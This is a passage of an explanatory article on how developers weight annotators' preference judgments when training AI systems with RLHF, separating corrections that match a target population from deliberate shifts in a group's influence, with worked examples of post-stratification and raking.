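# Weighting Annotator Groups: Matching a Population versus Assigning Unequal Influence

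## How annotators' judgments are combined, and why their weights matter

Companies that build AI systems train and test them on people's judgments of which outputs are good. The people who give these judgments, as ratings, labels or choices between outputs, are called annotators. Some are paid workers on data platforms, and others are volunteers or ordinary users of a product. Developers combine the judgments of many annotators, and the method they use determines how much each person influences the result. A weight is the number by which a developer multiplies one annotator's judgments before combining them with everyone else's.

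The annotator pool is the people who supplied the judgments. The target population is the people the data should represent, such as UK adults or everyone who uses a certain product. The two seldom match. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, describe typical pools as convenience samples (whoever was easy to recruit) that overrepresent some demographic groups and underrepresent others. Developers can use weights to correct that mismatch or, for different reasons, to give a group more or less influence than its size would give it.

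### Preference data

Much of what annotators produce is preference data, meaning records of a person comparing or scoring outputs. Typically the annotator reads a prompt, sees two answers from a language model (a program that generates text) and picks the better one. Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (February 2026) that developers collect choices instead of writing rules because nobody can state precisely what people value in an answer. Most people can, however, tell a good answer from a bad one, and far more easily than they could write a good one.

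Annotators can rate or rank answers. A rating scores a single answer, for instance from 1 to 5, while a ranking records only which answer the annotator preferred. Developers mostly train on rankings. Some interfaces also let annotators mark how strong the preference is, on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale without one. This detail is often lost. Lambert notes that in early work at the AI company Anthropic, researchers collected preferences on an eight-point scale but reduced them to a choice of A or B for training, so weak and strong preferences counted the same. Rankings are also relative, so when both answers are wrong, the annotator picks the less wrong one.

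Lambert calls the exact balance between human and AI-generated preference data in the latest models unknown, but human judgments are still in use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a July 2026 model, states that the company engages workers through data platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave).

### From choices to a trained model

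The standard way of training on such data is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes its simplest form. Annotators rank outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. If several people judged the same output, the developers combine their judgments. They then build a reward model, a second program that takes a prompt and an output and returns a score, which in effect predicts how much people would like the output. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce high-scoring outputs more often.

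To get from choices to scores, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for contests between pairs. In the notation of Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, the probability that a person prefers answer $y^1$ to answer $y^2$ on prompt $x$ is

$$P(y^1 \succ y^2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y^1)}}{e^{r(x,y^1)} + e^{r(x,y^2)}}$$

where $r$ is the score, or reward. Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning, and an answer whose reward is one point higher has a chance of about 73%. The developers adjust $r$ until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. They measure the misfit on each comparison by a number called the loss, which is small if the formula gave a high probability to the answer the annotator chose and large if it gave a low one. Then they look for the $r$ that makes the total loss smallest.

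In the formula, the reward $r$ depends only on the prompt and the answer, not on who was judging, so when two people choose differently on the same pair, no $r$ can fit them both. The fitted reward is a compromise that depends on how much each person's comparisons contribute to the total loss, and weights change those contributions. Weights work the same way in direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the comparisons, because DPO also minimises a loss added up over comparisons.

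Preference data are also used to rank finished models. Arena, a public website, shows visitors answers from two anonymous models and asks them to vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the leaderboard comes from a Bradley-Terry model fitted to these votes, which scores whole models rather than single answers. Visitors may vote as many times as they like. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which announces the site's open-source ranking code, mentions a reweighting feature, but it is meant to treat models that have appeared in few comparisons fairly, not to balance the influence of voters.

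### The weights in unweighted data

When a developer sums the loss over all comparisons without weights, each comparison counts equally, so annotators who supply more comparisons have more influence. Someone who supplied 200 comparisons has twenty times the influence of someone who supplied 10. Nobody chose that ratio, and it may reflect only who had free evenings, clicked faster or stayed on the project longest.

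The same imbalance appears between groups. A group's share is its fraction of the total influence. For example, if 50 annotators under forty supply 200 comparisons each and 50 older annotators supply 10 each, the younger group supplies 10,000 of the 10,500 comparisons. It makes up half the pool but has about 95% of the influence.

How much data each annotator contributes depends on how researchers process the data as well as on working hours. Sana and colleagues trained on PRISM, a public dataset introduced in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), in which people score up to four answers to the same opening prompt. They turned every pair of unequal scores into a comparison, so a person who gave four answers four different scores supplied six comparisons, while a person who gave all four the same score supplied none. This rule gives more influence to people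 who tend to draw fine distinctions. Later weighting cannot restore the influence of anyone left with no usable comparisons.

### Averaging within people first

Per-annotator normalisation removes the effect of volume by averaging in two stages. The developer first averages each person's loss over that person's own comparisons, and only then averages over people. If annotator $i$ supplied $N_i$ comparisons, and $\ell_j$ is the loss on comparison $j$, the person's average loss is

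$$L_i = \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j \text{ by } i} \ell_j$$

and the loss for the whole pool of $n$ people is the plain average of the $L_i$. Each comparison from the person who made 200 now carries 1/200 of a voice, each one from the person who made 10 carries 1/10, and both people add up to exactly one. Sana and colleagues, who build this step into their training, use the phrase "one person, one voice". In the invented pool the under-forties drop from 95% of the influence to 50%, which is simply their share of the pool.

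Deliberate weights come on top. With a weight $w_i$ for each person, the loss becomes

$$L = \frac{\sum_i w_i L_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

and equal weights bring back one person, one voice. Another way to picture it, which the same researchers point out, is as a lottery: draw a person with a chance proportional to $w_i$, then draw one of that person's comparisons at random, and train on it. Drawing comparisons straight from the whole heap would bring up the busy annotator twenty times as often.

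A developer who skips the first stage can easily misread the effect of a weight. Without normalisation, doubling the weight of a person with 10 comparisons gives that person the influence of 20 comparisons, which is still a tenth of the influence of the annotator with 200.

Normalisation gives annotators equal influence over the dataset as a whole, but not necessarily on each topic. Suppose the annotator with 200 comparisons spent 190 of them on computer code and 10 on harmful content, while the annotator with 10 spent all of them on harmful content. Before normalisation, the two had the same influence on questions of harm. Afterwards, the second has twenty times as much as the first, so a developer who cares mainly about harm would do better to normalise within that topic. Normalisation also gives a careless mistake by the second annotator twenty times the weight of one by the first.

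### Where the weights change the result

How much the weights matter depends on why annotators disagree. Kirk and colleagues place questions on a spectrum from the objective (what is the capital of France?) to the subjective (is abortion wrong?). At the objective end, an annotator who prefers the answer "Lyon" has made a mistake. If all annotators make such mistakes equally often, the weights don't change the average result, only how much random noise is left in it.

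Now suppose a user asks a chatbot for a joke about priests. One answer tells a mild joke, and the other politely declines. Some annotators see harmless teasing and choose the joke, while others see contempt for people's faith and choose the refusal. They all understand the joke but disagree about whether it does harm. Suppose all the comparisons in the invented pool concern requests of this kind, and only three people in ten in the target population are under forty. Annotators under forty choose the joke 80% of the time, and older annotators choose it 30% of the time.

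| How the judgments are combined | Share of the under-forties | Support for the joke | Reward of the joke minus reward of the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every comparison counts equally | 95% | 78% | +1.24 |
| Every annotator counts equally | 50% | 55% | +0.20 |
| Each age group counts by its size in the population | 30% | 45% | −0.20 |

The last column is the gap in reward at which the Bradley-Terry formula reproduces the support in the previous column. Training on the first row pushes a language model strongly towards telling the joke, while training on the third row pushes it weakly towards declining. The annotators and their choices are the same in every row.

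The arithmetic behind the table is short. If one group has share $s$ and chooses the joke with frequency $p_1$, and the other group chooses it with frequency $p_2$, total support is $s\,p_1 + (1-s)\,p_2$. Changing the first group's share from $s$ to $s'$ therefore moves support by

$$(s' - s)(p_1 - p_2)$$

If two groups' opinions are 50 points apart, reducing one group's share from 50% to 30% moves the combined result by 10 points, which is the change in share (0.2) multiplied by the difference in opinion (50). If the groups agreed, that difference would be zero and changing their shares would have no effect.

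Weights also matter when some annotators make more errors than others. Someone who clicks at random chooses the joke half the time, whatever they think of it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes multiplying each annotator's loss by a reliability score, which can combine how consistently the person answers over time, across different wordings and across different orders of presentation. The score concerns how well a person judges, whatever group they belong to. Measuring reliability by agreement with the majority would be a mistake, because a careful annotator from a small group with views of its own would then look unreliable.

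Disagreement about harm is probably often more than error. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which annotators' political views and racial attitudes affected what they judged to be toxic. Whether a developer should treat such differences as error depends partly on the annotators' task. Coyne argues that disagreement is noise around a single target if annotators are applying the designers' own policy on jokes. If their task is instead to show what a community considers harmful, the developer wants to estimate the spread of opinion, and the percentage of people on each side is better training data than a yes or no.

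Many developers keep only the yes or no. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) describes the majority vote as the standard way to combine several people's labels on the same item. It tested reward models trained on majority labels and others trained on each annotator's label separately, and found that the standard methods rewarded a decisive answer about as much when annotators had diverged as when they had agreed. A majority vote also hides most of the effect of weights. The first two rows of the table, 78% and 55%, both become "the joke wins", so changing the weights enough to lower support by 23 points would not change the training label, but a further 10-point drop to 45% would reverse it.

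## The two purposes of a weight, and how to tell them apart

A developer who gives an annotator a weight of 25 may be correcting the pool to match the population, deliberately giving a group more influence, or doing both. The weight alone doesn't show how much of it comes from each purpose, but a short calculation does, using the group's share of the pool and its share of the population.

### One pool, three results

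In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 annotators, 980 belong to a majority group and 20 to a minority group. The minority makes up 5% of the target population but only 2% of the pool. All 1,000 judge the same chatbot answer, and 30% of the majority and 80% of the minority call it harmful. The developer blocks an answer if "harmful" judgments make up at least half of the total weight.

Without weights, the result is 0.98 × 30% + 0.02 × 80% = 31%. If the developer gives each group its share of the population, it is 0.95 × 30% + 0.05 × 80% = 32.5%. If the developer decides that the two groups should have equal influence, it is 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 80% = 55%, and the developer blocks the answer. (The 55% is also much less precise than the other two figures, because half of it rests on 20 people.)

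Matching the population moved the result by 1.5 points, and giving the groups equal influence moved it by another 22.5. The minority needs 40% of the influence to bring the result up to 50%. It is only 5% of the population, so correcting the pool to match the population could not have changed the decision. The decision changed because of the developer's view of how much influence the minority ought to have.

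### Splitting a weight into two factors

Let $S$ be a group's share of the pool, $P$ its share of the population and $Q$ the share of influence that the developer wants it to have. Suppose each annotator counts once before weighting. If every member of group $g$ has the weight $w_g$, the group's share of the total influence is

$$\frac{S_g w_g}{\sum_h S_h w_h}$$

where the sum runs over all the groups. Setting each group's weight to $Q/S$ makes each product $S_g w_g$ equal to $Q_g$. The chosen shares add up to 1, so the bottom of the fraction is 1 and every group gets exactly the share the developer wanted. Multiplying $Q/S$ above and below by $P$ then splits it in two:

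$$\frac{Q}{S} = \frac{P}{S} \times \frac{Q}{P}$$

The correction factor, $P/S$, repairs the make-up of the pool. It is above 1 for a group with too few annotators and below 1 for a group with too many. The influence factor, $Q/P$, is the departure from population share. A group whose influence matches its size has an influence factor of 1, and a group with twice that influence has a factor of 2. For each minority annotator in the example, the numbers are:

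| How the developer combines the judgments | Correction factor | Influence factor | Weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 2.5 | 0.4 | 1 | 31% |
| Population shares | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 32.5% |
| Equal influence for the two groups | 2.5 | 10 | 25 | 55% |

The correction factor is the same in every row because it depends only on the pool and the population. In the top row, a developer who uses no weights still leaves the minority with an influence factor of 0.4, which means two-fifths of the influence its share of the population would give it.

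Majority annotators have a weight of about 0.97 when the developer matches the population and 0.51 when the groups have equal influence. In the equal-influence case, one minority annotator counts as much as 49 majority annotators. The formula fails if a group has no annotators, because $S$ is then zero. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) makes the same point about systems that combine several components, each representing a different perspective: no later weighting can recover a perspective that none of the components contains.

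Survey researchers already publish weights in parts. According to the European Social Survey's *Weighting* page, the survey's final weight combines an adjustment for people's different chances of selection, one to match the population by age, gender, education and region, and one for the size of each country. The survey releases these components along with the final weight, so a researcher can see what each one does.

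### What if everyone had annotated?

If every member of the target population judged the answer, the pool would be the population, so $S$ would equal $P$ and the correction factor would be 1 for every group. The influence factor would not change. In a population of a million, equal influence would still give each of the 50,000 minority members a weight of 10 and each of the 950,000 majority members a weight of about 0.53. A developer can therefore test any group's weight by asking whether they would still want it if everyone had taken part. Any part of the weight they would drop was there to correct the pool.

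Knowing the weight is not enough to answer this question, because the same weight can occur in cases with very different answers. Suppose the minority made up 45% of the population instead of 5%, with the pool and the judgments unchanged. Equal influence would still require a weight of 25 for each minority annotator, because $Q$ and $S$ would not change. But the correction factor would be 22.5 and the influence factor only 1.1. Matching the population would give 52.5%, so the correction alone would lead the developer to block the answer.

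A group's size in the pool is no better guide to a developer's purpose. Pew Research Center's *Oversampling is used to study small groups, not bias poll results*, published shortly before the 2016 US election, describes a survey in which 543 of the 2,245 respondents were Hispanic, or 24% of the sample compared with about 15% of the population. Pew recruited extra Hispanic respondents so that it could report their views in detail, then weighted them back down to 15% for national results. The Hispanic respondents' correction factor was about 0.62 and their influence factor was 1. An AI developer could likewise recruit 200 minority annotators instead of 20 to learn more about their views, without giving the minority extra influence on the combined result.

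Even the rule for choosing $Q$ can mislead. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how people in 131 countries had answered survey questions. A language model, rather than human annotators, wrote several perspectives for each demographic group in a country, and a model then predicted the answers that would go with each perspective. They combined the groups' predictions by population share, equally, or with extra weight on smaller groups, and measured each combination's distance from the real survey results, where 0 is a perfect match. With the model Phi-3.5, the average distance over the full set of questions was 0.275 for population shares and 0.267 for both alternatives.

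Wu and colleagues found that weighting groups equally gave slightly more accurate results than weighting them by population share. The predictions for larger groups tended to contain more error, which helps explain why relying on those groups less improved accuracy. Although equal weighting looks like a decision about fairness, they add that it is not a universal fairness rule. With everyone's real answers, its advantage would have vanished, because combining each group's true result by population share gives the true national result.

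Asking whether a weight would remain if everyone annotated distinguishes the two purposes only for weights on groups. A reliability weight would also remain, since some people would still be careless, but it changes a group's share only if carelessness is more common in some groups than in others.

### Is matching a population a value choice too?

A critic could reject the distinction by arguing that matching a population is also a value choice. Someone has to decide which population matters, and giving each member an equal share is a principle, familiar from elections, that measurement can't establish.

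The choice of population can change the result. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, point out that people who call for representative decision-making about AI seldom mean representative of a whole nation. They usually mean the people a system affects, or its "stakeholders", and people disagree about who those are. Suppose the 5% in the example is the minority's share of UK adults, but the minority makes up 20% of the product's users. Matching the users gives 40% instead of 32.5%. If the answer makes fun of the minority, the developer might say that only the people it makes fun of matter, which gives 80%. The influence factor is 1 in all of these cases, so a developer who wants a particular result can sometimes get it just by choosing the population.

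Large surveys also differ on whether each person should have equal influence. The European Social Survey interviews similar numbers of people in countries of very different sizes, then uses a population weight to give each country influence in proportion to its number of residents aged 15 and over. Without this weight, according to the survey, combined figures might be biased towards smaller countries. The European Values Study offers a weight that makes every country count the same. It multiplies each respondent's influence by 1,000 divided by the size of their country's sample, as documented by the data archive GESIS (2022).

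Suppose a survey has 2,000 respondents in each of two countries, one with 40 million people and the other with 1 million. If 30% agree with a statement in the large country and 80% agree in the small one, the combined figure is 31% with population weights and 55% with equal weights for each country. Both figures are correct. The 31% is the share of people who agree across the two countries, and the 55% is the average of the two national percentages. A researcher comparing countries might well prefer the average.

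This makes the objection harder to answer, because a developer can describe almost any set of weights as matching some population. In the chatbot example, a poll would find the same 55% in an imaginary country where the minority made up half the population.

The two purposes still differ in what could prove the developer wrong. Once the developer has decided to count every UK adult equally, the claim that 32.5% of them would call the answer harmful is true or false, whatever anyone thinks about fairness. The census might put the minority at 8% of adults, in which case the figure should be 34%. Or the 20 minority annotators might be unusual, perhaps because they all came from the same website. If only 60% of the whole minority would call the answer harmful, the true figure is 31.5%. A better census or a larger survey would reveal these mistakes.

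No survey could show that the minority should have had 40% of the influence instead of 50%. Someone who disagrees with the 50% has to argue about what the minority is owed or how much harm a wrong decision would do. Choosing the population to match also requires this kind of argument, which is why Wu and Bodhwani ask researchers to declare whose preferences they are trying to match. Once they have declared this, whether the weights match that population is a factual question, and a developer can get it wrong.

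Population weights also give the same overall result when a group is divided, as one would expect of a factual estimate. If the developer splits the majority into a northern and a southern group, their population shares still add up to 95%, so the matched result for the whole population stays at 32.5%. Equal weights lack this property. Wu and Bodhwani note that splitting one perspective in two can increase its influence even though nobody's opinion has changed.

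Disputes about data often mix the two kinds of argument. Chasalow and Levy retell a case from the 1880s, in which American life insurers charged Black customers the same price as white customers for two-thirds of the benefit. The insurers defended this with the 1870 census and other data, which showed higher death rates among Black Americans. Their opponents replied that those rates stemmed from the era of slavery and could change, so they were a poor basis for predicting future deaths. Later data could support or refute this factual claim. The opponents also argued that equal insurance was a matter of right, which would hold even if the insurers' figures were accurate.

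### What the annotators are for

Whether a developer should weight groups differently from their population shares depends on what the annotators are there to do. Coyne distinguishes three roles, which he calls extension, evidence and authority, and each has different consequences for group weights.

In the extension model, annotators apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to look at. Coyne's main example is the 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they marked down annotators who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Population shares don't matter here, because designers who think the chatbot answer is harmless can overrule everyone who called it harmful, whichever group they belong to. Coyne also expects such a pool to resemble the designers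 more than the public.

In the evidence model, annotators help the designers learn something. Coyne separates evidence about what a community thinks from evidence about whether something is in fact harmful. The obvious way to find out what a community thinks is to weight each group by its share of the population, as a poll does. In the example, this gives 32.5%. A developer who gave the minority half the influence would misreport the community's views.

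Evidence about harm is different, because some people may be better placed to notice it. Coyne draws on standpoint epistemology, which holds that a person's social position affects what they can know. Suppose the chatbot answer contains a phrase that members of the minority recognise as an old insult, while most other people have never heard it used that way. The 80% is then better evidence of harm than the 32.5%, which largely measures how many people know the insult. For this purpose, Coyne recommends a diverse pool over a proportionally representative one.

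However, diversity does not determine what $Q$ should be. Twenty minority annotators may be enough to reveal the insult, and the developer could then look it up without weighting anyone. If the developer uses weights, they should depend on how much better the minority judges this kind of harm. That could justify giving minority annotators nearly all the influence on questions about insults and no extra influence on questions about medicine.

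This kind of extra influence would also still apply if everyone annotated, because most of the population would still not recognise the phrase. So an influence factor above 1 can be justified by a claim about who knows more, as well as by a claim about what is fair. If the phrase turned out to have no such history, or the majority recognised it just as well, the claim about knowledge would be false and this reason for the extra influence would disappear.

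In the authority model, the annotators decide what the system should do, even if the designers disagree. Coyne compares them to a small legislature. They have this authority partly because they are a random or representative selection of the public, and partly because the designers agreed to be bound by their decisions. The natural starting point is therefore representation in proportion to population, which again gives 32.5%. But Coyne mentions a view that groups should have some influence even when they are too small to get a representative. On that view, $Q$ could be higher than $P$ for the minority. He does not say how much higher, and nothing in the authority model leads to 50%.

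Weights alone also probably cannot give a pool this kind of authority. A correction factor of 2.5 gives the 20 minority annotators the influence of 50 people, but it does not change how the developer found them. If they signed up for paid work on a website, nobody selected them to represent anyone. This may not matter much for evidence about public opinion, if their views are typical of their group. It matters more if their authority depends on how they were chosen.

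The wording of the question should also fit the role. One of Coyne's examples of an evidence question is whether the annotator thinks most people would find an output offensive. A minority annotator who is personally offended might correctly answer "no", because most people wouldn't be. If the developer multiplies that answer by 25, the minority's prediction of majority opinion gets great influence, and what the minority finds offensive gets very little. A developer who wants to give the minority more say has to ask people for their own view, or ask them what the system should be allowed to do.

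Coyne thinks that no single role suits everything annotators judge. He recommends extension for matters of style, evidence about facts for a medication dose, evidence about community views for offensiveness, and authority for whether a chatbot should take sides in a political controversy. He therefore proposes collecting and processing judgments on these matters separately. The weights would have to be separate too. If each annotator had a single weight for the whole dataset, giving the minority more say about insults would also give it more say about doses and tone.

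### Giving the wrong reason for a weight

Developers do not always describe their methods accurately. Coyne uses the word "misattribution" for cases where the public account of how annotators shaped a system is inconsistent or does not match how the developer used them. He worries mainly about responsibility. A company might say that representatives of the public decided what its model may say, when it had selected annotators who agreed with it and overruled the others. If the model then does harm, part of the blame seems to fall on the public's representatives, although the company made most of the decisions.

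Weights can cause a similar confusion. Suppose the developer in the example blocks the chatbot answer and explains, "We reweighted our data to correct for the underrepresentation of minority annotators." A factor of 2.5 does correct for underrepresentation. The remaining factor of 10 gives the minority equal influence, and the answer would not have been blocked without it. Equal influence may have been the right choice, but the developer has described it as a technical correction. Critics are then likely to argue about sampling, even though they disagree with the decision about influence.

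The word "representative" makes this easy to do, even in good faith. Chasalow and Levy show that it can mean a proportionate match to a population, but some AI researchers use it for datasets with equal numbers from each subgroup. A developer who gave two groups of very different sizes equal influence could call the data representative in the second sense, and many readers would assume the data matched a population. Chasalow and Levy also warn that the word gives data scientific authority whether or not the data deserve it.

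The opposite mistake is to present a correction as a decision about values. Suppose the developer uses only the factor of 2.5 and announces that minority voices now count two and a half times as much. This is true of each minority annotator, but it is misleading about the group, whose influence has risen from 2% to 5%, its share of the population. The developer might get credit for generosity, and opponents might accuse it of favouring the minority, when the weights only correct for the group's underrepresentation among annotators.

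Pollsters know the second problem well. Pew Research Center wrote its explanation of oversampling because the practice had drawn attention in the final weeks of the 2016 campaign as a possible source of bias in presidential polls. In its survey, Hispanic respondents made up 24% of the sample instead of 15%, and the weights counted each one as less than two-thirds of a person. Either number alone could suggest bias, for or against Hispanic respondents, but multiplying the sample share by the weight gives 15%.

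An AI developer can prevent both mistakes by publishing $S$, $P$ and $Q$ for each group and naming the population that $P$ describes. For the minority in the example, the three values are 2%, 5% and 50%. Readers can then check the 5% against a census and ask the developer to justify the 50%.

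## Computing weights that match a population

A correction factor is easy to compute when one characteristic splits the pool into two groups. But developers usually want to match several characteristics, such as age, education and region, so they also have to handle combinations of them. Survey researchers have three standard methods for this: post-stratification, raking, and multilevel regression with post-stratification. The methods need different information about the population, but all make assumptions about the people who never annotated.

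### Post-stratification

Post-stratification computes the correction factor $P/S$ separately for each cell, meaning a group defined by a combination of characteristics, such as older people without a degree.

Suppose 100 annotators have each compared a short answer with a longer, more cautious one, and the developer wants to know which answer a country's adults would prefer. The developer sorts the annotators into cells by age (under forty, or forty and over) and education (degree or no degree), then calculates each cell's share of the pool. According to the census, 40% of adults are under forty, half of them have degrees, and a quarter of older adults do. These figures give each cell's share of the population. The developer divides that share by the cell's share of the pool to get the cell's weight.

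| Cell | Pool share (S) | Population share (P) | Weight (P/S) | Prefer the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, degree | 40% | 20% | 0.50 | 30% |
| Young, no degree | 20% | 20% | 1.00 | 50% |
| Older, degree | 20% | 15% | 0.75 | 60% |
| Older, no degree | 20% | 45% | 2.25 | 80% |

Without weights, 50% of the pool prefers the longer answer. With them, the figure is 61%, mostly because older people without degrees now have 45% of the influence instead of 20%. The same 61% comes from averaging the last column by population share:

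$$\hat{\theta} = \sum_c P_c\,\bar{y}_c$$

Here $\bar{y}_c$ is the average judgment in cell $c$. The pool shares have dropped out of the formula, so it doesn't matter how many annotators each cell has, as long as there are enough to estimate $\bar{y}_c$.

Often there aren't enough annotators to fill every cell. As Arletti, Tanturri and Paccagnella (2025) explain in *Making Online Polls More Accurate*, the number of cells is the product of the number of categories in each variable, so it grows very fast as variables are added. Two sexes, six age bands, four levels of education, five ethnic groups and twelve regions make 2,880 cells. A pool of 1,000 annotators would leave at least 1,880 of them with no one to weight.

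Hartman, Hazlett and Sterbenz (2021), in *kpop*, ran into this problem with an October 2016 poll of 2,052 American voters. They took their target population from a survey of 44,932 voters and tried to post-stratify on eight characteristics, including party, income and education. Even after they merged many of the categories for age, income and education, 60% of the cells in the larger survey had nobody in the poll. Without the merging, 86% of the cells had nobody in the poll, and those cells held about two-thirds of the people in the larger survey.

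A developer who leaves out the empty cells and scales up the rest assumes that the missing people judge like the average of everyone else. In the example, having no older annotators without degrees would leave 45% of the population unrepresented and lower the result from 61% to about 45%. Merging an empty cell with a similar one is usually better, but everyone in the merged cell then gets the same weight. Cells with only one or two annotators can give those people very large weights, which makes the result less precise.

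Some evidence suggests that sparse cells can make weighted estimates less accurate than unweighted ones. In *Correcting Sociodemographic Selection Biases for Population Prediction from Social Media*, Giorgi, Lynn and colleagues (2021) predicted four measures of health and wellbeing in American counties from the language of about 6 million Twitter users. They weighted the users to match each county's population, but standard post-stratification and raking did not improve the predictions and often made them less accurate. They blamed sparse cells and having to guess each user's age, sex, income and education from their tweets. When they merged sparse categories, smoothed the estimates and corrected the guesses, weighting increased the share of variation their predictions explained by an average of 17.8% over the unweighted version. Developers who ask annotators for their age and education don't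 have to guess them, but they still face the problem of sparse cells.

Post-stratification also needs the population share of every cell, which a census table may not provide. Giorgi and colleagues note that researchers seldom have the joint distribution (how the characteristics combine) for more than two or three characteristics. Researchers may know that 40% of adults are under forty and 35% have degrees, without knowing how many are both. One shortcut is to multiply the two figures, which gives 14%, but that assumes age and education are unrelated. If half of the adults under forty have degrees, the true figure is 20%.

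### Raking

Raking needs only the margins, meaning the population distribution of each characteristic on its own. It adjusts the weights to match one margin at a time, then repeats the cycle because each adjustment disturbs the earlier ones. Researchers can take the margins from different surveys. Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018), in the Pew Research Center study *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, call raking the most common weighting method for public opinion surveys.

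With the same 100 annotators, the developer might know only that 40% of adults are young and 35% have degrees. In the pool, both figures are 60%. The developer first adjusts for age, multiplying the weight of every young annotator by 40/60 and of every older one by 60/40. The ages now match, but people with degrees still have 56.7% of the influence. So the developer multiplies their weights by 35/56.7 and everyone else's by 65/43.3. This corrects education but lowers young annotators' share of the influence to 36.5%, so the developer needs another round of adjustments.

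| Step | Young, degree | Young, no degree | Older, degree | Older, no degree | All young | All with degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted pool | 40.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Match age | 26.7 | 13.3 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 40.0 | 56.7 |
| Match education | 16.5 | 20.0 | 18.5 | 45.0 | 36.5 | 35.0 |
| Match age again | 18.1 | 21.9 | 17.5 | 42.5 | 40.0 | 35.6 |
| Match education again | 17.8 | 22.1 | 17.2 | 42.9 | 39.9 | 35.0 |
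| Limit | 17.8 | 22.2 | 17.2 | 42.8 | 40.0 | 35.0 |

After two rounds, the weights are within a tenth of a point of their final values. Each annotator's weight is their cell's final total divided by the number of annotators in the cell. The weights are 0.45 for young annotators with a degree, 1.11 for young annotators without one, 0.86 for older annotators with a degree and 2.14 for older annotators without one.

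*balance* (Sarig, Galili and Eilat, 2023), which describes a free weighting package from Meta, lists three rules for when to stop adjusting the weights: after a fixed number of rounds, when every margin is close enough to its target, or when the weights have almost stopped changing. It also warns that the order of the characteristics can affect the result. If the developer in the example stopped after the first round, education would match its target exactly and age would be 3.5 points off. Reversing the order would leave education off target instead.

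The order of the adjustments doesn't affect the weights that raking converges to. Many sets of weights would match both margins, and *Optimal Representative Sample Weighting* (Barratt, Angeris and Boyd, 2020) shows that raking finds the one with the highest entropy, which roughly means the most evenly spread. The paper cites a proof that raking converges, but this is only possible if some set of weights matches all the margins. Suppose every young annotator had a degree and no older one did. The young and the graduates would then be the same people, and no weights could give that group both 40% and 35% of the influence, so raking would switch between the two figures forever.

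### What raking leaves unchanged

Matching both margins does not make the four cells match the population. Raking can't change how strongly age and education are associated in the pool, so it gives young people with degrees 17.8% of the influence, although they are 20% of adults.

The odds ratio measures the strength of that association. Among the young annotators there are 40 with degrees for every 20 without, which is odds of 2 to 1. Among the older ones the odds are 20 to 20, or 1 to 1. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of 2:

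$$\frac{40 \times 20}{20 \times 20} = 2$$

Within each age group, matching age multiplies the numbers of graduates and non-graduates by the same factor, so the odds of having a degree don't change. Matching education multiplies all graduates by one factor and all non-graduates by another. This changes the odds in both age groups by the same proportion, so the ratio between them doesn't change. The odds ratio at the limit is therefore still 2. In the population it is 3, because the odds are 1 to 1 among young people and 1 to 3 among older people.

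How much harm this does depends on the judgments. Let $d$ be the difference between the raked share and the true share of young people with degrees. Since the margins are correct, the share of older people without degrees must be off by the same $d$, and the other two cells by $-d$. The error in the result is then

$$d\,\left(\bar{y}_{YD} - \bar{y}_{YN} - \bar{y}_{OD} + \bar{y}_{ON}\right)$$

where Y and O stand for young and older, and D and N for degree and no degree. In the example, having no degree adds 20 points to support for the longer answer in both age groups. The bracket is 30 − 50 − 60 + 80 = 0, so raking gives 61%, exactly like post-stratification. If instead 80% of older people without degrees preferred the longer answer and only 30% of everyone else did, the bracket would be 50. Post-stratification would give 52.5% and raking 51.4%, an error of about one point.

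The error can be a lot bigger. Hartman and colleagues imagine a population divided equally between women with degrees, women without, and the same two groups of men (strictly, everyone who isn't a woman). A policy has the support of 80% of women with degrees and 20% of everyone else, so overall support is 35%. Now suppose half the sample are women and half have degrees, but three-quarters of the women have degrees and only a quarter of the men do. Both margins already match. Raking would leave every weight at 1 and report support of 42.5%. (In the paper's own table three-quarters of the men have degrees too, which puts the education margin at 75%. Reversing the men's split makes both margins match, as the paper intends, and the 42.5% stays the same.)

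Something similar may have happened in polls of the 2016 US election. Hartman and colleagues note that many pollsters failed to weight by education, and that even those who did often missed the shortage of white Midwestern voters with less education. Because this group is defined by education, race and region together, matching each characteristic separately might not have corrected the shortage.

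Raking can also distort the results for a single group, even when the overall result is correct. After raking, graduates have 45% of the young people's influence, when they should have 50%. Sarig and colleagues advise against using raked weights to study a subgroup such as young adults if the joint distribution is available. A developer who used raked weights to train a separate model for younger users would have this problem.

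If the census does publish a table for two of the characteristics together, the developer can treat their combinations as one more margin. Mercer and colleagues at Pew Research Center matched every pair of demographic characteristics this way. To avoid empty cells, they first merged some categories for the pairs, for instance by reducing race and ethnicity to white and non-white. This method falls between simple raking and full post-stratification.

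### Multilevel regression with post-stratification

Post-stratification uses each cell's average as is, even if the cell contains two people. Multilevel regression with post-stratification (MRP) replaces that average with an estimate that also uses responses from annotators in other cells. It then averages the cell estimates, weighted by population share, just as post-stratification does with the raw averages.

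The estimate comes from a statistical model of how judgments vary with age, education, region and so on. The model combines each cell's own average with a prediction based on similar cells, which statisticians call partial pooling. In a simplified version, the estimate for cell $c$ is

$$\hat{y}_c = \frac{n_c}{n_c + k}\,\bar{y}_c + \frac{k}{n_c + k}\,m_c$$

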